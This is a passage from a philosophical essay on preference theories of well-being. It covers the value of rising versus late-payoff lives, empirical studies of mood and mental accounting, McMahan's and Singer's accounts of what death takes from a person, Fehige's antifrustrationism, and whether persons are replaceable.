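where *b* is how much the person likes improvement and *c* is how much they dislike unevenness. For Temkin's rising life, the gaps are 40, 60, 60, 40 and 0, so *I* and *U* are both 200. For the falling life, *U* is the same but *I* is −200. The rising life is therefore better by 400*b*.

If we apply the formula to L year by year, using the fixed-total rule, both *I* and *U* are 585, and the value of L is 30 + 585(*b* − *c*). F stays at 120 because its rewards come at regular intervals. L is better than F only if *b* exceeds *c* by more than about 0.15. But anyone who dislikes unevenness and chose to have the French dinner on the first Saturday and the lobster later must have a *c* greater than their *b*. So for about half of the museum visitors, L's late success would lower its value. Loewenstein and Prelec designed the formula for sequences such as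 these dinners, and people may feel differently about careers.

### Two small wins or one large one

Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, asked 87 Cornell students to compare a man who wins $50 in one lottery and $25 in another with a man who wins $75 in one lottery. Fifty-six thought the man with two wins was happier, 16 chose the other man and 15 saw no difference. We would expect this if each extra dollar adds less pleasure than the one before and people enjoy each win separately. Thaler and Johnson later asked whether someone would be happier if wins of $25 and $50 came on the same day or two weeks apart.

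Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, put both questions to about 500 Americans online.

| Who is happier? | Original study | Li and Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 64% | 35% |
| One win of the same total | 18% | 12% |
| No difference | 17% | 52% |
| Wins two weeks apart | 63% | 35% |
| Wins on the same day | 25% | 40% |
| No difference | 12% | 24% |

Most people now saw no difference between two wins and one, but about three-quarters of those who did still chose two. On the second question, the preference for spacing wins out disappeared. The replication included seventeen problems, of which these were two. In *Mental accounting under the microscope*, an editor's report on the final version, Chambers (2025) counts eleven as supported, three as having mixed support and three as unsupported.

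Even the original result would give a preference theorist little reason to favour F. The students were guessing how happy equal sums of money would make other people, and preference strengths already account for diminishing returns.

### How often people feel good

Diener, Sandvik and Pavot (1991), in *Happiness Is the Frequency, Not the Intensity*, come closer to measuring how people feel as they live their lives. Three groups, of 42, 62 and 107 people, recorded their moods for six to eight weeks and filled in questionnaires about their happiness. The share of time in which people felt more good than bad predicted their answers much better than the intensity of their good feelings did. On one questionnaire, frequency had at least about twice the weight of intensity in every group. Frequency also better predicted ratings by friends and by an expert.

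Across several studies, seven people felt good more than 80 per cent of the time but only mildly, and their happiness averaged 7.86 out of 10. Three people had very intense good feelings but felt good less than half of the time, and their happiness averaged 3.00. These groups are tiny. Intense happiness is also rare, and people in one sample reported extremely positive moods on only 2.6 per cent of days.

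Diener, Sandvik and Pavot add that intense happiness often has a downside. People who work long and hard for a goal feel more joy if they reach it and more distress if they fail. People who have strong positive feelings also tend to have strong negative ones, with a correlation of 0.80 in one comparison.

"Frequency" here means the share of time someone feels good, not how often they get something they want, so this finding doesn't directly support a frequent-reward life. Emil would score as high as Nora if he enjoyed most of his mornings in the archive, even without a finished dictionary. A study lasting a few weeks also provides little evidence about a success that takes forty years. The results matter most to hedonists. They matter to preference theorists to the extent that people want to feel good, as nearly everyone does.

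### Taking the preferences at face value

Someone who accepts a global theory can treat many of these results as evidence about which lives are better. The people planning dinners knew what each evening in the sequence contained and still cared about the order. A preference theorist who tells them that only the sum should matter is overruling their preferences, which preference theorists usually object to. On this reading, the experiments show that many people have global preferences about improvement and variety, and lives that satisfy these preferences are better for them.

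This works better for people's choices about their own lives than for their judgments of strangers' lives. Jose's welfare depends on what he wanted, and the students were not told whether he would have given up forty years of freedom for fame after his death. Rozin and Stellar asked how good each life was "for you personally" and how good it was in general, and the answers were nearly the same. So the students may have been applying a general standard to every life rather than saying which life they would want to lead.

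These preferences also depend on how the question is asked. The Harvard students wanted the French dinner soon when they considered it by itself, but later when they considered it together with a dinner at home. A global theorist can say that the second preference is better informed, since it takes in more of the person's life. But this reply does not work for the James Dean effect, because someone who rates the shorter life higher would probably still accept five mildly pleasant years over dying now, even when considering their whole past.

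### Treating them as a bias

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake. They do not believe that anyone offered a dry towel after sixty seconds would have kept their hand in the water, and none of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The students violated the principle that adding misery makes an experience worse and adding pleasure makes it better, which Fredrickson and Kahneman say "has the force of a logical principle".

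People judge long episodes by a few moments, especially the last, even when this leads them to choose more pain. They seem to judge whole lives in the same way. If so, they would prefer lives with good endings whether or not endings matter to welfare, so their preference in the philosophers' cases is no evidence that endings matter. Kahneman and colleagues think that people also use selected moments to stand for the whole when they look ahead, so the argument applies even to readers of Velleman, who have both lives described on the page and don't have to rely on memory.

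Loewenstein and Prelec's two explanations for why people like improvement add to the suspicion, because neither supports the claim that a rising life is better when total welfare is equal. First, people may foresee that they will look forward to each rise in salary, get used to each level and dislike any cut. They would then expect more pleasure from the rising sequence, so their choice is compatible with simply adding up welfare. Second, people may see a series as a set of gains and losses and give the losses more weight, without considering how it would feel to live through it.

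The argument is strongest against Fletcher, because the extra weight he gives to the last hours of life looks very much like the peak-end pattern. It also casts doubt on Parfit's preference for fifty great years over an endless drab life, since neglecting duration would mislead us there. It is weaker against Velleman, whose two lives are equally long and who tells readers that their totals are equal. Kahneman and colleagues say that people can take duration into account but neglect it because they don't attend to it, so drawing attention to the totals should reduce the error. Velleman's marriage example is also about whether later happiness redeems earlier effort, and the cold-water experiment involves no such relation. Dorsey thinks relations of this kind matter but agrees that the order of bare sensations does not.

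We cannot assume that adding a mildly good period to a life must improve it, because critics of the additive view dispute this. It is harder to doubt that adding thirty seconds of pain makes an experience worse. A fairer test would show people both lives side by side, point out the lengths and totals, and ask whether they still preferred the shorter or the rising one. Rozin and Stellar's students could not look back at their earlier ratings, so they never made that comparison.

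Even a perfect test might leave two sincere preferences in conflict. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add some minutes of milder pain to a procedure so that the patient remembers it less badly. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but those who had experienced both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should count. Concurrentists judge the added minutes by what the patient wants during them, which is for the pain to stop. A global theorist has to decide whether the patient's later verdict on the whole procedure can outweigh that wish.

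## What death takes from a person with unfinished aims

The people who rated a wonderful life more highly when it ended abruptly gave little weight to what the person lost by dying. Suppose Emil dies at sixty-five with the dictionary half done. He loses the years he would have had and whatever he would have come to want and get in them. His wish to write the dictionary will never come true, and his thirty-five years of work have led to nothing.

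These losses don't always occur together. A newborn who dies loses a whole future but has no plans, and so no wasted effort. Someone who dies at ninety, a week before finishing a book, may lose little time but loses an aim they have pursued for decades. Someone who dies the day after deciding to write a book has an unmet aim but almost no wasted work.

### Which preferences give a reason to live

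Bernard Williams argued that anyone who wants something has a reason to resist whatever would stop them from having it, and death stops people from having most of what they want. But a *conditional* preference, which matters only if the person is going to be alive anyway, gives no reason to stay alive. McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, gives the example of wanting to scratch an itch. It would be just as good if the itch went away, so nobody needs to stay alive to scratch it. A *categorical* preference does give a reason to go on living. Parents who want to see their children grow up would not be content just to stop wanting it. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, mentions desires that extend beyond the next night's sleep, such as wanting to complete one's studies or to have children.

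McMahan uses the distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences to answer a version of Epicurus's argument that death cannot be bad for the person who dies. On this version, death removes preferences, and a preference that no longer exists cannot be frustrated. McMahan replies that losing a preference is harmless only when the preference is conditional. If a drug erased Emil's wish to write the dictionary and left him alive, he would still not have got what he wanted. McMahan thinks that if this is bad for someone who outlives the wish, it should also be bad for someone who dies with it. Concurrentists will deny that the frustration of a wish Emil no longer has can be bad for him, but they can still say that the drug, or his death, deprived him of a benefit.

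Some preferences are neither conditional nor categorical. McMahan's example is wanting justice in El Salvador when one can do nothing to bring it about. The person wants this whether or not they live to see it, and their death does not make it less likely. If Emil only wants the language to have a dictionary, and a colleague will finish the work, his death does not thwart his wish, but it does if he wants to write the dictionary himself.

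A categorical preference can be for something small. Nora would rather have her week at the coast than stop wanting it, so this preference gives her some reason to live until the summer. A reply published with Singer's text makes a similar point about animals. A cow on her way to greener grass has to stay alive to get there, even if she has no concept of death.

McMahan also thinks that satisfying a conditional preference adds nothing to welfare, although frustrating one reduces it. He uses this to answer Parfit's drug case, since the daily injections would then add nothing to the addict's total. Likewise, if all forty rewards in the frequent-reward life, F, were like scratching an itch, F would be worth 0 on the fixed-total rule instead of 120.

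### What an early death leaves

Suppose F's rewards are worth having and L's goal counts as frustrated at full strength if death prevents it. The table uses the fixed-total rule. "Lost" means the difference between the shortened life and the full forty years.

| Death after | F has had | F has lost | L has had | L has lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 | 105 | −30 | 60 |
| 20 years | 60 | 60 | −30 | 60 |
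| 39 years | 117 | 3 | −30 | 60 |

An interrupted F still contains every reward that came before death, while an interrupted L contains only a frustrated preference, even if death comes a year before the end. Yet if death comes after twenty years, it takes the same amount from both. If Emil's early death seems more tragic than Nora's, this may be because he had had so little by then, not because death took more from him.

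Under the time-of-desire view with the per-period rule, L's loss grows from 1,350 after five years to 2,370 after thirty-nine, because a frustrated preference counts for more the longer the person has held it. F's losses are the same as in the table.

L is emptier than most real lives whose rewards come late. McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, argues that striving for something often contributes to well-being too, and cites Bertrand Russell's view that people who get everything without effort miss an essential part of happiness. If Emil wanted to spend his days tracking down words, he had much of what he wanted long before sixty-five.

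### Journeys and investments

In L, the loss on the fixed-total rule stays at 60 however much work the person has done. Many people think it should grow as the work progresses. Peter Singer once compared the lives of self-conscious beings to journeys. If Nepal bans tourism when he is only idly thinking of trekking to a monastery near Mount Everest, he will be slightly disappointed. He would be far more disappointed if he had already arranged time off work, bought a non-refundable ticket or walked most of the way. On this view, preventing a life from starting is like preventing a trip that nobody has planned. Death becomes worse as people set goals and work towards them, and less bad again near the end of life, when they have reached most of their goals or are unlikely to reach them.

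In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin (1993) describes a similar curve. He says that most people find the death of an infant terrible, that of a three-year-old worse and that of an adolescent worse still. Their sense of tragedy rises until late childhood or early adolescence, stays level until at least early middle age, and then falls. If only the number of lost years mattered, it would fall from birth onward. Dworkin's explanation is that an adolescent has formed ambitions, made plans and become attached to people, and that others have invested in her too. Her death frustrates these investments, while a death in old age comes after most of them have been realized.

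Dworkin asks how much intrinsic value a death wastes, and he distinguishes this from the value of a life to the person living it. A preference theorist can therefore use only part of his explanation. The years that parents spent raising their daughter do not make her death worse *for her* unless she wanted those years to lead to something.

Nora's case also shows that investment cannot be the whole explanation. If she died at thirty-five, she would leave only some tomato plants and a holiday booking unfinished. But she would also lose about 350 wishes that she would have formed and satisfied by seventy. Her death would be very bad for her even though she had invested almost nothing.

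### The sunk-cost objection

The loss from death can grow with the effort a person has put into an aim, even if that effort is a sunk cost and we count only what lies ahead. Suppose the trek to the monastery would be worth 10 to Singer, and preparing for it would lower his welfare by 6. A ban on the trek before he prepares would deprive him of a net gain of 4, but a ban afterwards would deprive him of the full 10, because the preparation is already done.

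Progress also makes success more likely. With a 3 per cent yearly risk of having to give up, L's expected payoff rises from about 9 at the start to 16 halfway through and 29 a year before the end. McMahan says an unmet preference adds to the badness of death only if the person would otherwise have satisfied it, or could reasonably have been expected to. Death therefore tends to take more from people who are close to their goals.

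We can test whether past effort matters in its own right by comparing two people with the same prospects. Emil is a month from finishing his dictionary after forty years of work. Ida is a month from finishing another, having taken over a nearly complete manuscript last year. She has wanted to finish such a dictionary for as long as Emil has, and just as much. If both die tonight, McMahan's account implies that Emil's death is worse, because it makes so much of his past futile. McMahan quotes Michael Lockwood, who compares the plans that an early death cuts short to "roads that lead nowhere". On this view, death makes Emil's earlier life worse by ensuring that his effort achieved nothing.

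People who think success can redeem a struggle have reason to agree. But if effort mattered regardless of its purpose, Emil could have made his death worse by pointlessly copying out every entry three times. A preference theorist can avoid this result by counting only Emil's wish that his work not go to waste, which is probably stronger than Ida's. Without that wish, he and Ida lose the same amount.

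### The strength of an interest in the future

McMahan rejects the idea that death is bad only because it leaves a person's present categorical preferences unmet. Infants have few of these preferences, such as wanting to be held, and presumably none while asleep, so the idea implies that death can be bad for an infant who is awake but not for one who is asleep. Death also deprives adults of things they do not yet want. Some people agree to have a child only because their partner longs for one, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything they cared about before. If they had died a year earlier, they would have lost this without ever having wanted it.

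A preference theorist can also count the preferences that the person would have formed and satisfied later. McMahan thinks this is a roundabout way of saying that the person loses future goods. This objection is weak because preference theorists believe that those satisfied preferences *are* the future goods. His example of a teenager is harder for some of them to answer. The teenager despises what he will care about in middle age, and would rather die young, though not yet, than become that person. McMahan thinks that dying now would still deprive him of the goods of middle age. A summative theory is compatible with this judgment, but a global theory based only on his present preferences is not.

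McMahan gives a future good less weight if the person now has only weak psychological connections to the later self who would enjoy it, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. He does so because, if all lost goods counted equally, the worst deaths would be those that come soonest after a person begins to exist, and most people do not think that a day-old baby loses more than a fifteen-year-old. In his 2025 article, McMahan states the account in terms of two variables: how good the future benefit would be when it came, and how strong the connections are between the individual now and then. An infant may have eighty good years ahead but is barely connected to the adult who would live most of them, so its interest in continuing to live is weak. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains that an early embryo, which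 has no psychology, has no such interest.

To show why connection matters, McMahan imagines a creature that has very pleasant experiences but remembers only the last few moments and has no conception of the future. It seems to have very little interest in staying alive, however pleasant its future would be. But a weak connection can still matter. If you learned, as in Williams's example, that over the next hour someone would erase all your memories, beliefs and desires and then torture your body, it would make sense to fear the torture.

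Nora differs from McMahan's creature because her memories, friendships and character last, even though her wishes don't. Emil has those connections and a forty-year preference, which McMahan counts as another connection. Suppose the weight of a future good falls by 3 per cent for each year until it arrives. For someone halfway through F, the remaining 60 units then count as about 44, and for someone halfway through L, the payoff of 30 counts as about 16. If L's lasting preference slows the fall to 1 per cent a year, the payoff counts as about 25.

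This resembles discounting, which seemed a poor way to judge how good a life was, but McMahan uses the weights to measure how much a person has at stake when they die. He can therefore say that death is a lesser misfortune for a baby than for a teenager, although the baby misses more years of good life. People who measure the harm of death by comparing lifetime totals will disagree. McMahan admits that his argument risks being circular, since one of his main reasons for the weighting is that it fits common judgements about early deaths.

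McMahan gives extra weight to goods the person already wants. The loss is greatest if the person wants the good when they die and would still have wanted it when it came. It is smaller if they would have come to want the good only later, and smallest if they want it when they die but would have lost interest by the time it came. Gary's two years in Japan would be in this last group if he had died at twenty-one. McMahan thinks even this is some loss, while concurrentists and Choo would say it is none.

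The wish to go on living matters in itself, but only a little. McMahan compares someone who wants to live to see their children grow up and finish a book with someone very old and ill who has almost nothing to look forward to but is terrified of not existing. Even if both want to live equally strongly, death is much worse for the first person. A preference theorist who weighs frustrated wishes by their strength will find it hard to give the second person's wish so little weight. They could perhaps give it less weight if the terror rests on a mistake about what death is like.

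### Thwarted aims as a separate harm

Classical utilitarianism holds that death is bad for the person who dies only because there will be fewer good experiences. Chappell suggests in *Value Receptacles* that death can also be bad because it thwarts important plans, projects and goals. How much harm this does depends on which projects death cuts short. Chappell also allows that death is sometimes a blessing.

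In the table, death leaves L's person 60 worse off because they miss a success worth 30 and have a frustrated preference worth −30. Chappell's additional harm corresponds to the frustrated preference. To test whether this counts the same missed success twice, imagine a neighbour of Emil's who has no interest in dictionaries but would have taken up the subject at sixty-nine and had a success just as good for him as Emil's. If both men die at sixty-five, each misses that success, but only Emil was trying to achieve it. If Emil's death seems worse for that reason, then thwarting an aim does harm beyond the loss of what the person would have gained.

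Whether a long project is worth starting depends partly on how bad it is for death to thwart it. If thwarting the project is as bad as completing it is good, starting it is a better prospect than wanting nothing only if the chance of success is above one half. If thwarting it is only a fifth as bad, any chance above one in six is enough.

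## Whether new satisfied preferences can make up for thwarted ones

On the simplest total, Emil loses 200 units by dying at sixty-five with the dictionary half done. A child born the same day who lives like Nora and has 400 small wishes satisfied would more than make up for that loss.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised this problem when he reviewed the first edition of Singer's *Practical Ethics*. Singer was then a preference utilitarian, so he thought we should do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. He held that killing someone who wants to live is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh that wish. Hart asked why new preferences created to replace the wish could not outweigh it, if other people's existing preferences could.

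### Singer's ledger

Singer replies that satisfying an existing preference is different from creating one in order to satisfy it. If you imagine yourself with someone else's unsatisfied preference, you want it satisfied, because that is what having the preference means. Whether you would want a new preference along with its satisfaction depends on what the preference is for. People take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but they don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. Singer concludes that creating and satisfying a preference is in itself neither good nor bad.

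He compares this to keeping a moral ledger. A new unsatisfied preference is a debit, and satisfying it cancels the debit without leaving a credit. On this *debit view*, the child's 400 satisfied wishes add up to 0, so they don't offset Emil's loss. The view also explains why most people think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die, but don't think anyone has a duty to have a child who will be happy. The miserable child's life would contain debits that nobody could cancel, while satisfying the happy child's preferences would only bring the balance back to zero.

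Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, finds part of this argument hard to reconcile with the ledger. Singer says that our response to a new preference depends on whether "the experience as a whole" will be desirable, which to Persson sounds like classical utilitarianism, the view that pleasant experiences are what matters. In the ledger, an appetite followed by a good dinner comes to 0, just like a thirst followed by a glass of water. If only the appetite is worth having, the difference seems to come from the pleasure. Singer can answer that we already want pleasure, so the dinner satisfies a preference we had before the walk. The examples are then consistent with the debit view, but they show only that people don't want a new preference that brings no pleasure and serves none of their aims. They don't settle whether people could benefit from coming to care about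 something new.

In a reply published with Singer's text, Leslie Francis objects that a utilitarian must allow larger credits to outweigh a debit. This is true if the ledger contains any credits. If it contains only debits, no number of new satisfied preferences could justify killing Emil, though killing him could still be right if it prevented greater frustration for other people who already exist.

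### Valuing satisfaction or valuing what people want

Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguish two things that a preference utilitarian might value. When people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake, the good thing might be *that they get what they want* or *that the rainforest survives*. Österberg defends the first reading, called the satisfaction reading, and Rabinowicz defends the second, the object reading.

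Only the satisfaction reading gives us a reason to create preferences. If getting what one wants is good in itself, we could add value by making more people want the rainforest to survive, provided it will survive. On the object reading, this would add no value, because the rainforest is no better off when one more person wants it to survive.

Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens* ("Value Based on Preference"), supports the object reading by appealing to what people care about. Someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity cares about understanding it, and may not also want to have satisfied wishes. Rabinowicz finds it hard to see why satisfying our wishes should be valuable if nothing we wish for is. He also connects the two readings with two ways of being impartial. A benevolent spectator wishes people well from the outside, while a participant imagines being each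 person in turn and takes over their preferences. Singer uses the participant's method when he asks what you would want in another person's place, and this method can only take over preferences that already exist.

The object reading rules out the creation of preferences only because Rabinowicz adds the restriction that people's actual preferences determine what is valuable, even in imagined situations where they would want something else. Without this restriction, the two readings may not differ in practice. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, points out that they can imply exactly the same level of welfare for each person, since on both readings a person gains whenever they want something and it obtains. Van Roojen (1996) suggests an object reading on which the preferences people would have in each situation determine what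 is valuable there. On that version, giving people preferences that will be satisfied could again be worthwhile.

McNaughton and Garrard (1996) argue that with the restriction, the object reading is no longer a form of utilitarianism, because it implies that a world could be valuable even if nobody in it had any preferences. The restriction also works better for new wishes than for new people. A rainforest can survive whether or not one more person wants it to, but a child has to exist to have a week at the coast. If we have a daughter who wants such a week, her wish is among the preferences people actually have, so her week is valuable and the world would have been worse without it. If we don't have her, nobody has the wish and nothing of value is missing. Whether creating her adds value therefore depends on whether we create her, so the restriction can't help us decide whether to do it.

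### Fehige's antifrustrationism

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) turns the debit view into a general theory of how good a world is. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, and calls this view *antifrustrationism*. He writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

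One of Fehige's examples appears in Dietz's *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (2023). We paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favour, and it is hard to believe that we have. Yet once someone has a wish, satisfying it seems to benefit them, however they came by it. Dietz imagines a woman who wants a copy of *The Song of Roland* because a hypnotist made her want one. She is better off if she gets the book, and a bystander who knew about the hypnosis would do her a favour by ordering it in advance. Antifrustrationism accounts for these reactions because the pill and the hypnosis each create a debit, which the paint and the book then cancel.

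Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, compares antifrustrationism with three other rules for adding up a person's preferences. *Totalism* adds up the strengths of the satisfied preferences and ignores the frustrated ones. *Differentialism*, which is Lukas's formula, subtracts the strengths of the frustrated ones from that sum. *Proportionalism* divides the total strength of the satisfied preferences by the total strength of all preferences. The table starts with a person whose satisfied preferences have a total strength of 60 and whose frustrated ones total 40. Each later row shows the effect of one change involving a preference of strength 10.

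| | Totalism | Differentialism | Proportionalism | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 20 | 0.60 | −40 |
| Gains a satisfied preference | 70 | 30 | 0.64 | −40 |
| Gains a frustrated preference | 60 | 10 | 0.55 | −50 |
| Gets something they lacked | 70 | 40 | 0.70 | −30 |
| Stops wanting something they lack | 60 | 30 | 0.67 | −30 |

Antifrustrationism implies that losing a desire is as good for someone as satisfying it. Hemmerich objects to this using the case of Beth, a prisoner who longs to be free. She can escape through a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that is certain to remove her wish for freedom. If only frustration counts, she should take the pill. In a second case, Anna is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, and she does. Under antifrustrationism her score is 0, the best possible. Hemmerich thinks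 any plausible rule on which new satisfied preferences add nothing will have a similar problem, because Anna has no frustrated preference to satisfy and so the rule implies that nothing could make her better off.

The other three rules have the opposite problem, because they imply that people can benefit from wanting something to be true when it already is, for example that 1 + 1 equals 2. On Lukas's formula, someone who formed a thousand such wishes, each with a strength of 0.1, would gain 100 units, as much as Emil gets from his dictionary. Hemmerich argues that people do have wishes of this kind. A school friend once told Hemmerich about Euler's identity, an equation linking the numbers *e* and π. Hemmerich wanted it to be true because it was beautiful, and still did after learning the proof.

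### Worse than no life

If satisfaction never counts as a gain, the highest score a life can have is 0, the same as if nobody had lived it. Nora, with 400 satisfied wishes and none frustrated, scores 0. If rain had spoiled one of her weeks at the coast, her life would score −1 and be worse than no life. Fehige accepts this conclusion.

Under the fixed-total rule, the frequent-reward life F and the late-payoff life L would both be worth 0. If a concurrentist also counted the waiting as frustration, F would come to −90 and L to −1,185. A long project would never be worth its risks under the rule, since success would add nothing and failure would leave L at −30. Someone with no preferences yet would do best not to acquire any, and the next best life would be one of small, quickly satisfied wishes.

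Singer thinks a universe of happy people is obviously better than one with no sentient life, even if the people die and cannot satisfy all their desires. He imagines several billion people who have friends, satisfying work and children, seek knowledge, and write music as good as Mozart's. He admits that a preference utilitarian could call the two universes equally good, and could attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to reproduce and care for our offspring. On the debit view, however, the universe with people in it is worse, because some of their desires remain unsatisfied.

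In 1993, Singer considered setting the zero point at some ordinary level of frustration instead. Hemmerich represents this by adding a constant to each person's score. With a constant of 50, a life with 20 units of frustration would score 30 and count as worth living. Singer conceded that this seems ad hoc, and if frustration is all that matters, it is hard to justify 50 rather than 5. Hart's challenge would also apply again, because every new life with less than 50 units of frustration would add to the total, and enough new people could outweigh one person's wish to live.

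Dietz objects to antifrustrationism on different grounds. People often resist the creation of preferences because they think we should respond to what a person already cares about, instead of producing as much satisfaction as possible. Antifrustrationism still measures a life by the amount of one thing it contains, namely frustration, although it seems to fit this thought. It therefore implies that Beth should take the pill, even though she wants to be free and not merely to stop wanting freedom.

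### McMahan's objections

McMahan grants that the debit view is right about conditional preferences, such as the wish to relieve an itch. Thirst, Singer's example, is usually a preference of this kind, although McMahan adds that drinking can be intensely pleasurable when one is thirsty enough. He objects to extending the view to categorical preferences, which give people a reason to go on living. If satisfying even these preferences only removes a privation, then no satisfaction is a positive good. People begin life with no desires, so they would start at zero and could never rise above it.

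He argues that no life could then be worth living unless something other than preferences gave it value, because everyone has some desires that are never satisfied and so would end up below zero. McMahan concludes that acquiring and satisfying a categorical preference must be a positive good for the person. He thinks that if this is true of someone who already exists, it should also be true of someone we bring into existence, which is what Hart needed.

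Singer could try to avoid this last step by counting new preferences only when they belong to people who will exist whatever we do. It would then be good for Nora to develop and satisfy a new ambition, but a child's future ambitions would not be a reason to create the child. McMahan replies that we would then have no preference-based reason to avoid creating a child whose every desire would be frustrated. Singer rejected this *prior existence* version of the theory for the same reason.

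McMahan also objects that on the debit view, new aims could not improve a life already under way. People are always satisfying old desires, and they need new ones for their lives to stay good. Suppose Emil had finished his dictionary at fifty. On the debit view, he would then do just as well to want nothing as to take up and finish another project. A defender might say that a new project serves a broader wish he already has, such as the wish to keep having a good life. McMahan answers that, on the debit view, a good life could consist only in satisfying the desires one already has. He also asks why anyone would want new desires if satisfying them did no good and they might end in frustration.

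The second part of this answer is weak, because a preference theorist doesn't require people to have reasons for what they want. If Emil at fifty simply wants something to work on, a second dictionary satisfies that wish. But not everyone has such a wish. Dietz mentions carefree teenagers and heartbroken lovers, who may want little or nothing from their distant future. Decades of ordinary good life would still seem to benefit them, but the debit view can count only the frustrations in those years, not the new satisfactions.

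Counting only categorical preferences, those that give people a reason to go on living, also helps with the cases that make creating preferences look pointless. The preferences in the cases of thirst, the red tree and the sum 1 + 1 give nobody such a reason. But someone can want to live in order to pursue a hobby, and Heathwood, whom Dietz cites, thinks that we benefit a friend by introducing them to a hobby they will come to love. A theorist who holds that only categorical preferences can add to a life can accept that introducing the hobby is a benefit without saying the same of painting the tree.

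The distinction doesn't deal with every case. A hypnotist could give someone a new purpose, and that person might then want to live in order to pursue it. Dietz quotes Connie Rosati's objection that such a purpose does not suit the person, because someone has changed the person to fit it. McMahan excludes the most extreme changes by adding that new preferences improve a person's life only if the person remains psychologically continuous to a high degree. This condition does not apply to preferences that come with a new person, because there is no earlier self for them to disrupt.

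### The dilemma for Singer's mixed theory

Singer avoids the bleak conclusion about birth by adding a second kind of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences. Pleasure, love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty might all have it. The debit view still applies to preferences, but a child's life can be worth creating for these other goods. Singer admits that this makes it hard to say what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

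McMahan turns this admission into a dilemma. Suppose a child's life would contain 50 units of these other goods and 20 units of unavoidable frustration. If the goods can outweigh the frustration, having the child adds 30 units. Suppose also that killing Emil would subtract 300 units, counting both his thwarted wishes and the other goods he would lose. If his death were somehow necessary for eleven such children to exist, their lives would add 330 units. The theory would then imply that killing him is better, and so that people are replaceable, though not one for one.

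Singer could prevent this by giving preferences absolute priority, so that no amount of pleasure or knowledge could outweigh even a small frustration. But then the child's 20 units of frustration would outweigh the 50 units of good, and having children would be wrong. McMahan concludes that the mixed theory implies either that people are replaceable or that nobody should have children.

A preference theory might give absolute priority only to the wish to go on living. Satisfied preferences could then outweigh a child's ordinary disappointments, but not the frustration of Emil's wish to live. But most people still want to live when they die, so most new children would eventually have that wish frustrated too. The theory would also have to treat killing someone as worse than creating someone who will die against their will, even though both lead to the same kind of frustrated wish. This is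 a rule about how we may treat people, and it doesn't follow from any total of satisfied and frustrated preferences.

### What a defender of the debit view can say

The best reply to McMahan is probably to distinguish a life worth *starting* from a life worth *continuing*. Suppose Nora, at thirty-five, wants with a strength of 50 to live to old age. If she does, her remaining years will contain frustrations with a total strength of 10. Dying now would add 50 units of frustration to her life and living on would add only 10, so she has a strong reason to live, even though both amounts lower the value of her life. McMahan's claim that no life could be worth living is then true only of lives that have not begun.

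This reply also preserves Singer's answer to Hart, since a new child's satisfactions would not cancel Nora's 50. But it doesn't protect a newborn, or a teenager who has stopped caring about the future. It also requires the defender to agree with Fehige about birth. Someone who is sure that Nora's life was worth starting, even with one week at the coast spoiled by rain, has good reason to reject the debit view.

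A less gloomy model likens preferences to promises. Johann Frick notes that we should keep the promises we make but have no reason to make extra ones just to keep them. Perhaps we likewise have reason to satisfy preferences that exist but no reason to create them. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that such reasons are still purely negative. The aim "if there is a preference, it is satisfied" is logically equivalent to "there is no preference that is unsatisfied", and the easiest way to achieve that is to have no preferences. On this model, then, there are things to avoid in creating someone but nothing to welcome in their existence.

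Dietz considers a view on which satisfaction can be a real benefit. Someone deciding whether to create a preference cannot count its satisfaction, but bystanders can, and so can everyone once the preference exists. The hypnotist therefore cannot justify the hypnosis by the pleasure of owning *The Song of Roland*, but should still buy the book once the woman wants it. This would give Singer an answer to Hart without Fehige's pessimism. The drawback, as Dietz says, is that how well someone's life goes would depend on who is judging it and when. A person who killed Emil to create a happy child could not count the child's satisfactions beforehand, but could count them as soon as the child existed.

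McMahan suggests another repair, which gives up the debit view. Singer could treat satisfaction as a positive good for those who exist independently of our choice, and use goods and evils that don't depend on preferences to explain why creating happy people is valuable and creating miserable ones is wrong. If the interests of existing people had priority, this theory would seldom if ever allow killing someone to make room for others. But without a further rule against killing, it would still allow killing someone to make room for enough new lives.

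In *Practical Ethics*, Singer thought preference utilitarianism had an advantage over hedonism because it could explain why persons are irreplaceable. He has since become a hedonistic utilitarian. McMahan describes the discussion of replaceability in Singer's 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek as brief and inconclusive, and argues that the change makes no difference to the problem. Utilitarians who count the good in new lives as a reason to create them must accept that people are in principle replaceable, whether that good is pleasure or satisfied preferences. They can deny this if they count only effects on those who will exist anyway.

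## What it costs to end one life and start another

Suppose someone always fills a certain place in the world. Each occupant lives to sixty, and then a newborn with the same pattern of life takes over. Vera, who is forty, gets one small thing she wants every year, worth 1. Otto, also forty, is working on a sixty-year project worth 60 when he finishes it. To keep the sums simple, both patterns start at birth, so a full life of either kind is worth 60. How much value would be lost if someone painlessly killed Vera or Otto today and the newborn took over at once?

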